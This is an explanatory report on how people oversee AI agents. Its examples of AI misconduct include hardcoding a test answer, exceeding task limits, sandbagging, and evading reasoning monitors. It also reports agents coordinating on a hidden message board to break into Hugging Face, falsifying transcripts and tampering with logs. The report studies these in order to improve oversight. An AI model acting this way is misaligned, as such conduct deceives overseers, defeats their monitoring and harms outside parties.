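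Another approach is to add an aid that directs the overseer's attention. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) tested this in simulated air traffic control, where a simple aid highlighted aircraft that might be in conflict and more advanced automation did more of the work. The highlighting could help people when only the advanced automation failed. When the highlighting failed too, people were worse at detecting the advanced automation's failure, apparently because they relied on the highlighting to show them where to look.

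The most promising remedy for fixation on one fault is a reminder of the neglected task. Wickens and colleagues cite a workplace study of interruptions in which a visual reminder gave a 28% advantage over no reminder. They also estimated, from the time people took to switch, that a sound is about 12% more salient than a visual signal. Neither figure comes from people handling a serious fault, when alarms may already be sounding.

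## What can be seen of an AI system

A reminder to check on an AI agent helps only if the overseer has something informative to check. Plant operators read instruments that engineers installed, whereas people who supervise AI agents mostly read text, much of it written by the agent.

### Six signals from one task

Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a calendar program that fails some of its 40 tests. The agent fixes most of the faults but can't fix the leap year fault, so it adds a line that returns the expected answer for the one date in the leap year test. The program now passes all 40 tests but still gets other leap years wrong.

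The developer could look for the problem in six places, including the action trace and the reasoning trace. An *action trace* is the record of the steps an agent took, such as commands run, files changed and pages opened. A *reasoning trace*, which AI companies often call a chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working on a task.

| Signal | What it shows | What it omits | Cost of reading it | Does the agent produce it? |
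|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final output | The result | How the agent got there, and side effects elsewhere | Minutes to hours, depending on the task | Yes |
| Test results | Whether the result passes certain checks | Anything nobody tested | Seconds | No, if someone else writes and runs the tests |
| Action trace | What the agent did, in order | Its reasons, and what it never looked at | High, because traces are long | Partly, since the agent often writes the descriptions |
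| Plan or summary | The agent's own account of its work | Anything the agent leaves out | About a minute | Yes |
| Reasoning trace | Some of the steps behind a decision | Anything the model works out without writing it down | High | Yes |
| Internal activity | The numbers the model computes with | What those numbers mean | Special access and tools | Yes, but not as text for a reader |

The test results for the calendar program look perfect, and the agent's summary might read "fixed the leap year fault". The offending line is in the final output, possibly among several hundred other changed lines. The action trace may show that the agent opened the test file just before adding the line, but an honest programmer might do that too. The reasoning trace could show what the line was for, if the model wrote that down.

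### Outputs, actions and summaries

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone. An agent can return a correct answer but delete a file or publish private data along the way. The paper also cites research in which experienced developers assumed code was correct because it passed its tests. If the agent can edit those tests, passing them is even weaker evidence that the code is correct, so the overseer should run a copy of the tests that the agent cannot change.

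An action trace covers more, but takes longer to read. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes the trace in Magentic-UI, an interface for an agent that uses a web browser. The trace contains the plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots taken at regular intervals. Nine of the 12 people who tried Magentic-UI found the trace too long, too repetitive or hard to connect to anything meaningful.

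A trace can also be wrong. When one participant asked the agent to order a pizza and side dishes, the log listed three items added to the cart. The participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. Like the valve lamp at Three Mile Island, the log did not show what the overseer cared about.

Omissions are harder to spot. When participants asked for every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, the agent often failed to scroll down to the appetiser section. A list of actions doesn't show the parts of a page the agent never viewed, so the overseer has to think of what might be missing.

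Reading an agent's plans and summaries is the way to follow it that takes the least effort, but also the one most likely to mislead. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on agents that misreported what their tools had returned or wrote reports that concealed failures. A summary is still useful as a list of claims to check against the other signals.

### What a reasoning trace adds

Sometimes the same actions fit both an innocent explanation and a worrying one. A model that does badly on a safety test may lack the skill, or it may be underperforming on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released that September, gives this as a case that actions alone can't settle.

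The system card reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra on simulated cybersecurity tasks. In a subset of runs chosen because violations were more likely, Astra always discussed the limits of its assignment in its reasoning trace, yet often went on to exceed them. The action trace would have shown the violations, and the reasoning trace also showed that Astra had not simply overlooked the limits.

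Reasoning traces are likely to be informative on hard tasks, because a model that can't solve a problem without writing out intermediate steps has to include some of those steps in the text. This argument doesn't apply when the model can do the task without writing anything, in which case the trace may contain a justification that had no influence on the result.

Researchers can test how much a trace reveals. OpenAI used a set of tests that Guan and colleagues published in 2025, in which one model does a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what it did. The tests come in three kinds:

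- The researchers change something in the task, for instance by adding a hint, and the monitor has to judge whether the change influenced the answer.
- The task has only a few possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- The researchers can measure some property of the result, such as whether a programming agent cheated, and the monitor has to predict it.

The score is the squared geometric mean of two rates, which is the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 90% of cheating and clears 80% of honest runs scores 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. A monitor that flags every run catches all the cheating but scores zero because it clears no honest runs.

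OpenAI ran the tests with monitors that saw only the reasoning, only the actions and outputs, or everything. Monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions and outputs, and longer reasoning traces generally helped. This is good evidence that the traces contain information an overseer can't get elsewhere, at least when nobody has given the model a reason to hide anything.

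### Reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

The same tests showed that Astra's reasoning traces reveal less than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists this decrease among the most important facts about the release. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter traces, including more that were empty or nearly empty. The gap was much smaller between traces of equal length, but it did not disappear.

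In one set of health questions, changing the question shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning trace gave what looked like an independent justification. On programming tasks that were impossible to do honestly, Sol tended to describe its workaround as bypassing a rule, while Astra more often described the same kind of workaround as ordinary tidying of the code. OpenAI doesn't treat this wording as proof of deliberate concealment, and it may not be deliberate, but it makes cheating harder to recognise.

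Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but not always because Astra behaved more transparently. On one task that involved leaking confidential figures, both models hid the figures in their output, but Astra hid them in more conspicuous places, so the monitor caught it more often.

OpenAI also measured *controllability*, a model's ability to follow instructions about its own reasoning trace. The researchers took questions from existing benchmarks and added an instruction, such as to avoid certain words or write only in lower case. They compared traces of similar length, because long ones are harder to control. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, or very roughly 550 to 950 words, the success rates were:

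| Model | Traces that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

In one case, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. It wrote a reasoning trace about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the right answer. An overseer reading that trace would learn nothing about how Astra reached the answer.

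Controllability measures how well a model can control its reasoning trace when asked, which is different from what it does unprompted. OpenAI treats it as an early warning because a model that can't control its trace probably can't disguise it.

To test for concealment more directly, OpenAI told models to carry out a sabotage task during a normal programming job and hide the sabotage from monitors. Astra was much better than Sol at evading monitors that had access only to reasoning, but it almost never evaded a monitor that had access to everything and was set to flag anything doubtful. A monitor like that would raise many false alarms in daily use. The system OpenAI runs ranks alerts so that only urgent ones page the security team, and Astra's sabotage sometimes didn't get the top priority.

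OpenAI cautions that its evidence of evasion comes largely from adversarial evaluations, in which the researchers told the model to evade monitoring. It also found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, which suggests that evasion is mostly a risk on tasks the model can do without written reasoning.

The caveat applies less well to the overall decrease in monitorability. Astra's traces were also shorter and less informative in tests where nobody told it to hide anything. In another evaluation, just telling Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning could make it write disproportionately little, which occasionally got it past monitors that saw only the reasoning. Astra can also do many more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models could, so a limit to such tasks is less reassuring than it would have been for those models.

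OpenAI's other reassurance is that Astra misbehaves less than Sol. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 past programming tasks in simulation, its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misbehaviour and 73 of Sol's. But these counts depend on how much the monitor catches as well as on how often each model misbehaves. If every flag was correct, but the monitor caught only 40% of Astra's serious misbehaviour and 80% of Sol's, the true numbers would be about 85 for Astra and 91 for Sol. The detection rate probably wasn't that much lower for Astra, because many serious violations are obvious from the actions alone, but the flag counts alone aren't enough to rule this out.

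Reasoning traces may not remain a reliable way to monitor AI systems. A 2025 paper cited by Gizmodo, whose authors include several OpenAI researchers, called them a valuable but "fragile" means of watching AI agents. After Astra's release, Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts were concerned about its looped architecture, in which the model passes its internal activity through the same layers repeatedly. They mainly feared that other companies would extend the technique until models did all their reasoning out of sight. OpenAI is confident that the architecture did not cause the rise in controllability but has not yet established what did.

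### Reading the activity inside a model

Measuring a model's internal activity could help where the reasoning trace is empty or misleading. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called *activations*, and transforms them through many layers before choosing each next word. Its developer can record all of these numbers and still not know what they mean. This differs from the warming tank, where the scale was hidden because no sensor measured it.

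A common way to interpret them is a *probe*. Researchers collect activations from runs where the model did something of interest, such as following a hint, and from runs where it didn't. They then fit a formula that separates the two groups:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

Here the a's are activations, and the researchers choose the weights w and the constant b to fit the examples. A positive score means a new run looks more like the first group.

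For example, a probe might use two activations, with weights of 2 and −1 and b set to −0.5. A run with activations 0.9 and 0.2 scores 1.1, so the probe flags it. A run with activations 0.3 and 0.6 scores −0.5 and passes. Real probes may use thousands of activations, but computing the score still takes very little time. Most of the effort goes into collecting examples with reliable labels.

Those labels limit what a probe can show. If all the examples of deception come from role-playing games, the probe may detect role play and miss a false report about a failed test. A high score also doesn't prove that the model used the information the probe detects to make its decision. Further training can change the activations, so researchers have to recheck the probe for each new version. Most people who use commercial agents can't use probes because they have no access to the activations.

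OpenAI is investigating activation monitoring, among other alternatives, in case reasoning traces become less useful. It says it is uncertain whether such methods will let it stay confident in its monitoring as models improve.

### The message board of July 2026

An informative signal is useless if nobody looks at it or understands its importance. In July 2026, OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on agents that it had meant to isolate from one another and from the internet. The agents used a shared internal service as a message board, and many of them then helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

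METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days to reconstruct what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 took part in the attack.

The investigators had the contents of the main board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They estimated that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of agents' activity on the board. Agents had falsified some entries in about 7% of the transcripts, although every case that METR found was a small and obvious test.

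The reasoning traces were often explicit. One agent wrote of the attack, "This is arguably unauthorized." Someone reading that at the time would have had good reason to stop the run.

OpenAI had noticed parts of the problem well before the attack, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July incident did not learn how significant this was |
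| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed an outage caused by heavy agent activity | OpenAI repaired the service, which also erased the board, and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems | OpenAI asked whether the break-in had affected its own data |
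| 19–20 July | Another alert led responders to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the tests |

The agents set up the new board on 8 July, and it ran for 11 days before the alert exposed it. The attack on Hugging Face had ended six days before the alert.

More visibility alone would not have fixed this. On 27 June, the responders saw the board and linked it to the test but did not treat it as a reason to stop, much like the airline pilots who looked at a mode label without working out what it meant for the aircraft. In May, the people who saw the warning signs were not the ones who later had to respond.

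OpenAI already used software to monitor reasoning traces in much of its other work, but not in these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) claims that the company's current monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about what they were doing. But OpenAI also used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour. If the current system includes those improvements, catching the same incident is an easy test. A page would also have helped only if someone had acted on it. OpenAI has since told responders to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

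The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents stuck on a task they could not solve had more reason to look for a way to cheat, so an overseer with time to watch only some of the runs could have started with the runs on those tasks.

Nobody could have read all 1,300 transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours per transcript. The full set would take 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work.

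METR therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only parts of it. One agent missed a large amount of data. Another summarised an incident in which an agent had given a malicious code change a harmless description, but the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

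The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR saw no sign that the analysts lied but was not confident it would have noticed if they had. Delegating the reading saved years of work, but the investigators then had to decide how much to trust another set of summaries.

### How a model's account of itself differs from a gauge

Much of the advice about gauges also applies to AI agents. An agent's summary and reasoning trace are like two displays fed by one sensor, because the same model writes both. An overseer gets more independent evidence from a test that someone else runs or, if the agent is shopping online, from looking at the cart itself.

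Unlike a gauge in an industrial plant, which works the same way whether or not anyone is reading it, a model can use information about who is watching to change what it does or writes. The closest case in a plant is sabotage in which an attacker falsifies the displays, but that attacker is separate from the plant.

In the July incident, agents adapted to a check that did not exist. Many wrote that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to see how they had found their answers, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. At least 20% of the agents in METR's data expressed a clear interest in tampering with those transcripts, and in every case that METR saw, the stated aim was to fool the scorer rather than people.

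The models made little effort to disguise their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. METR isn't sure why, but suggests that OpenAI's practice of trying not to train models on their reasoning traces may have left them unconcerned about who reads the traces. A developer who rewarded models for innocent-looking reasoning might get innocent-looking text without any change in behaviour. Avoiding such rewards may not be enough to keep traces candid, though. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure of this kind on Astra, yet Astra's control over its reasoning trace grew during training.

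A model is also harder to test because it can respond to being observed. An overseer can check the tank's thermometer by raising the target temperature two degrees, and a thermometer that passes will work the same way the next day. A model may behave differently if it treats the situation as a test. When Apollo Research tested Astra for deception, the model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Partly for this reason, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra either way.

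The effect may also make a model look worse than it is. In the AI Security Institute's simulated tasks, Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and it may have attacked targets there that it would have left alone in reality. The institute has not determined whether this happened, and notes that models in earlier incidents wrongly described real environments as simulated before exceeding their limits.

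Overseers can rely less on an agent's account of its actions if they keep records where the agent cannot alter them. In July, several agents considered editing the logs inside their own working environment. Some tried, but others wrote that those logs were not the authoritative record, and METR judged that these agents were right.

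## What people overseeing AI agents inspect

A log that an agent cannot alter is useful only if somebody reads it. Several studies from 2026 looked at what people read when they oversee agents, mostly in software development. People often check only the finished work, and they often do so by reading something quicker, such as a plan or a test result. Many miss the error even when they check actively.

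### How developers review an agent's work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at least weekly. The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They listed files it must not delete, drafted plans with it, and split large jobs into pieces they could test separately. They rarely watched the agent work, and most never looked for its reasoning. Some relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run.

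Developers did most of their checking after the agent had finished. They found this hard because they had not written the code, and one compared it to reading someone else's handwriting. Whenever the agent fixed a mistake, they felt they had to reread everything, since the fix might have changed other parts. The researchers found four shortcuts that developers used to cope.

| Shortcut | What the developer avoids | When it fails |
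|---|---|---|
| Treat the plan as a record of what the agent did | Reading the code | The agent departs from the plan |
| Treat passing tests as proof of correct code | Reading the code | No test covers the fault |
| Skim the changes and explanations | Reading them in full | The fault is in a detail that looks ordinary |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects | Learning the subject | The agent is wrong in a way only an expert would notice |

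One developer had shipped a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had read every line and thought the code "looked legit". The developer would have gained little from looking harder, like the pilots who saw a mode label without understanding it. Another developer gave the same task to two agents and trusted the answer more if they agreed. This helps only to the extent that the agents make different mistakes, just as two sensors check each other better when they have separate power supplies.

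Developers used the shortcuts selectively. One approved every line of code that colleagues would depend on, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. The researchers interviewed the 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of whom worked at the researchers' own company. Most developers gave the agent small tasks that it finished quickly, which may be why so few watched it work.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a later survey of 115, a larger sample that gives a rough idea of how common these habits are. 74% said they reviewed an agent's changes by hand, 67% said they checked its reasoning trace or logs, and 39% said they used another tool or agent to check the work. Among the 107 who answered the later questions, 69% said they interrupted or redirected agents when necessary, so watching agents at work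 may be more common than the earlier interviews suggest. But 42% said they sometimes stopped reading the reasoning early or skipped it because of limited time, fatigue or the amount of text.

### Finding errors in a long trace

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues measured how well people find mistakes when they can see an agent's action trace. They ran three studies with Magentic-UI, the web-browsing agent whose log miscounted the pizza order. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

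In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets for four visits. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six cases, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

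Several participants opened the trace only if the final answer looked wrong. A total based on an estimated ticket price looks as plausible as a correct one, so they would have no reason to open the trace.

The second study tested three shorter ways to present a trace. The *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions in order. The *citation* version was a short text with links to the evidence. The *specification* was a checklist of requirements for the answer, with a list of the agent's assumptions. Participants judged whether the answers to finished tasks were right, and they could still open the full trace.

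| Presentation | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on all answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 63% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 8.7 minutes |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows sensible steps without showing whether the agent carried them out properly. Developers take the same risk when they judge an agent's work by its plan. However, each presentation had its own three tasks, so the specification may have done best partly because its tasks were easier to judge.

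For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around the specification and linked each item to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages and averages.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
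| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing one (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught as many wrong answers with either interface. People using the new one made two more correct judgements overall, only because none of them rejected a right answer. The new interface seemed to make people faster at finding errors, but also more confident when they missed them. Both differences are uncertain because there were so few participants. The 95% confidence interval for time is consistent with no effect, and the one for confidence only just excludes it.

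The green ticks on the checklist may have caused some of the extra confidence, because they looked like the results of checks. The researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's own account, so participants saw a tick beside any requirement the agent claimed to have met, even if the claim was false.

### Checks that miss the defect

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) distinguishes three meanings of "oversight". *Perceived oversight* is how carefully and successfully people think they checked. *Behavioural oversight* is what they visibly did to check, such as running a test or rereading the requirements. *Effective oversight* means they found and fixed the fault.

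To compare the three, the researchers gave six short programming tasks and a coding agent to 36 people with at least basic Python skills. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed an automatic check because of a defect in two others. In the last two, the code had a *silent defect*, which broke one of the requirements but still passed the check. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent.

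The researchers had usable results for 71 tasks with a silent defect. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of them.

| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required check | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem that was not there | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
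| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In one task, the agent had to write a program that added up a member's charges and subtracted any refunds, but its program ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, and testing a cancelled charge, though sensible, would not. Testing a £50 charge followed by a £50 refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero but the program gives £50.

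The paper's results show that in 35 of the 71 tasks, participants produced the evidence needed to expose the defect, although its conclusion states that they never did. They fixed the defect in 26 of those 35 tasks and in two of the other 36. Better programmers and easier defects probably account for some of that gap. Success varied from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, and from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

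Participants were almost as confident when they failed as when they succeeded. On a scale of 1 to 5, their confidence averaged 4.3 and 4.2 in the two rounds when they had fixed the silent defect, and 4.1 and 3.9 when they had not. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks they failed.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, at 4.1 for defects they caught and 3.5 for those they missed. These ratings were useful only for comparing one person's tasks, because people who generally rated themselves highly did not check more than others. Participants also spent almost twice as long on tasks where they caught the defect, though some of that time may have gone into repairing it. Those who fixed the defect spent a larger share of their time not typing, presumably because they were reading or thinking. Eye tracking did not reliably predict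 who would succeed.

After the first three tasks, participants learned which of their solutions had failed. In the next three, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They made extra checks about as often as before, in just over 90% of tasks, but more of those checks were relevant to the defect. Practice could explain some of the improvement, and at least one participant had begun to suspect that the tasks contained traps.

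A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the effect could easily be much smaller.

### Attention to permission requests

Many agents ask the overseer for permission before they run a command or change a file. Each request gives the overseer a chance to stop a mistake before it does harm, but a long job can produce dozens of requests.

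Salerno and colleagues asked 107 people how they handle these requests, allowing more than one answer. 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them, 32% looked mainly at the file the request named, and 21% approved by default. Elsewhere in the survey, 70% said they paid close attention to permissions. Here too, people may oversee agents less closely than they think, although both figures are self-reports.

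About a third of survey respondents (33.6%) said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, and 31.8% said they watched an agent less closely after it had performed reliably. The true figures may well be higher, since people do not always notice that their attention has slipped.

In the survey, 77% of respondents said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. Nearly everyone was more willing to let an agent read files than change them.

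Usage records avoid the problem of self-report, but the company that makes the agent publishes the figures. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

An approval rate alone can't show whether an overseer is reading the requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 should be refused. An overseer who reads every request and refuses those 30 has an approval rate of 97%, but so does one who refuses 30 at random and stops only about one of the bad requests.

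To reduce approval fatigue, Anthropic offers an option that lets the AI decide on most permissions itself, with safeguards that monitor actions before they run. Anthropic introduced this option in March 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026), and it became the default on several plans later that year. Anthropic reports that it matched or outperformed manual review on every measure tested. Matching manual review may not be difficult, since people click through most prompts, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run without interruption.

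Asking people to set rules in advance does not necessarily help either. Salerno and colleagues summarise an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Some were asked to approve each action, some had an AI model review the actions, and some wrote their own rules beforehand. Of the three methods, the rules blocked the fewest actions that exceeded the agent's remit. People had set most of their rules to "ask", so they were still prompted to decide, and a person had explicitly approved most of the actions that exceeded the remit.

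In February 2026 Anthropic published data on how oversight changes with experience. Blockchain News reports that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% of turns to about 9%. This may mean that experienced users stop approving every step but still watch, and step in when something looks wrong.

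However, higher interruption rates do not prove that people watch more closely. A turn can include many actions. If a new user's turns averaged five actions and an experienced user's averaged 20, the new user would interrupt once per 100 actions and the experienced user once per 220. Someone who approves each action also has less need to interrupt, because they can refuse an action instead.

The rise in automatic approval also has more than one possible cause. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's text, notes that Claude Code asks users to approve every action by default, so some may be changing a setting they never liked. People who distrust the agent may also stop using it long before their 750th session.

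### Which shortcuts are worth taking

As in the experiments on complacency, a missed error does not by itself show that someone checked too little. Suppose a permission request takes 10 seconds to read properly, and a harmful action takes five hours to repair. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, reading each request saves an average of 1.8 seconds of repair, so it isn't worth the time. If one in 500 is harmful, reading saves an average of 36 seconds and is worthwhile.

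On these figures, it is sensible for people to save effort by approving routine requests without checking them and stopping to check deletions. The main danger is treating reading as harmless. Reading a file of passwords changes nothing, but if the agent then sends them to an outside service, restoring a backup won't undo the leak. Most respondents seemed aware of this, as 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data.

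Watching a reliable agent less is also reasonable if the overseer knows how reliable it is, but silent defects may prevent them from knowing. Suppose an agent leaves a silent defect in 10 tasks out of 100, and its user finds four of them, roughly the detection rate in the experiment. The user will think the agent fails 4% of the time when it fails 10%. If the user then checks less carefully and finds only two in the next 100 tasks, the agent will seem to have improved.

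Relying on tests can save a great deal of work. A developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues argued that nobody would need to read the code if the tests were guaranteed to capture everything the designer wanted. That is right in principle, but such a guarantee is very hard to get. In the programming experiment, all the silent defects passed the check they were given. Overseers who rely on tests should therefore spend some of the time they save considering what the tests leave out.

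The participants made a clearer error in the 23 tasks with only general checks, because they spent effort and learned nothing about the defect. By Sheridan's reasoning, rerunning an example that already works is rarely worth the effort, because it will rarely change what the overseer does. Asking the agent to "check the code" can help if the agent finds the fault, but a reassuring reply is weak evidence because the same agent made the mistake.

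One participant noticed that the supplied example did not test whether the program ignored capitalization, tested it, and saw the program fail. Others could do the same, without necessarily checking more, by going through the requirements and testing each one that no existing test covers. They would need to understand the task well enough to recognize a correct result, which may be why programming skill mattered more than experience with agents.

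### Necessary adaptations or poor design

Dhanorkar and colleagues consider shortcuts necessary because agents produce more than anyone can read. Overseers adapt by settling for checks that are good enough, and researchers who expect them to follow everything set a standard nobody can meet. People in the other studies gave similar reasons for taking shortcuts. One participant in the programming experiment felt the tasks were low stakes and would have checked more if they had mattered.

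Mitchell and colleagues argue that current designs keep people from overseeing agents effectively. Users have to do their own work while supervising an agent that interrupts them with approval requests and shows its activity in a form that is hard to follow. They also lose practice in the skills they need to judge the result, as Bainbridge warned about plant operators.

The paper also describes how this could get worse if developers train agents on users' approvals. A tired user who approves fluent summaries will reward the agent for writing more of them, so later agents could become easier to approve without becoming more accurate. This is plausible, but the paper does not show that it has happened. The evidence that people lose skills by using agents is also indirect, since it includes users' own accounts and an early study of brain activity during essay writing.

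These views can both be right, because a shortcut can be the best response to a badly designed tool. Samir Passi is an author of both papers. The disagreement matters more in deciding what to do next. Someone who sees shortcuts as necessary will try to make them safer, while someone who blames the design will try to make people stop and think.

Mitchell and colleagues favour asking people to record their own judgement before they see the agent's, requiring a check before consequential actions, and grouping related changes for review. They also recommend breaks and regular practice at doing the work without AI. They concede that users may dislike tools that make them think harder. They answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, by arguing that agents take actions, whereas search engines return pages for the user to judge.

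The experiments give each side some support. People using Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' redesign still caught 13 of 24 wrong answers, so a clearer display may not be enough. But in the programming experiment, people improved after feedback although the interface stayed the same, so design was not the only thing limiting their performance. None of the user studies tested the pauses and prior judgements that Mitchell and colleagues recommend.

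These results come mainly from software work and web searches, on tasks that usually took minutes. The interviews and surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit, and the experiments used small samples. People in experiments know they are being tested, which may make them more careful than usual, but they also have little to lose from a mistake. The share of errors they missed is therefore a poor guide to the share people miss at work. None of the researchers followed overseers through whole working days, as Vicente and colleagues did in nuclear control rooms.

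Salerno and colleagues suggest that a permission request should show whether the user can undo the action, so that people can save their attention for actions that can't be undone. They also want users to be able to reject a whole approach as well as a single action. One interviewee refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and kept working. The interviewee could not tell whether the agent had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusals.

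## Dividing attention among many AI agents

Most people in these studies supervised one agent or a handful. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. With that many agents, people can look at only a tiny part of the work and must choose which part. Researchers began studying a smaller version of this problem more than twenty years ago, when they looked at how one person supervises several robots.

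### How many agents one person can supervise

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, use the term *fan-out* for the number of robots a person can operate effectively at once. It depends on how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention, called its *neglect time*, and on how long the person needs to put it back on course, the *interaction time*:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

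Suppose a coding agent works well for 18 minutes, and a developer then needs 2 minutes to read its question and give it new instructions. During those 18 minutes, the developer can spend 2 minutes on each of nine other agents, so the fan-out is 18 ÷ 2 + 1, or 10.

Typing takes up very little of the interaction time. Olsen and Goodrich divide that time into choosing a robot, finding out what situation it is in, planning what it should do, and turning the plan into instructions. They thought that finding out the situation probably limits fan-out the most, however capable the robots are. Giving agents longer tasks can therefore reduce fan-out. An agent that works for 54 minutes may produce so much that the developer needs 9 minutes to review it, which lowers fan-out from 10 to 7.

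Neglect time is harder to judge for an AI agent than for the robot in Olsen and Goodrich's example, which stopped when it met a tree or a rock. An agent that has misunderstood its task may keep writing code with no sign of trouble. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates how long a robot can manage alone from how long the person thinks it can. A developer who distrusts the agent in the example and checks it every 6 minutes has a fan-out of only 4. One who leaves each agent for an hour could nominally supervise 31, but each agent would spend 42 minutes of that hour stuck or doing poor work. When Perkins and colleagues tested their model, they found that the two most common older models overestimated fan-out.

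### How waiting lowers the number

The basic formula assumes that agents need help one after another and that the overseer notices each time at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added two delays. An agent may have to wait because the overseer is busy with another one, or because the overseer has not noticed that it needs anything. Both delays are added to the interaction time in their formula, with these results for the coding agents:

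| Delays included | Calculation | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 ÷ 2 + 1 | 10 |
| 1 minute in the queue | 18 ÷ (2 + 1) + 1 | 7 |
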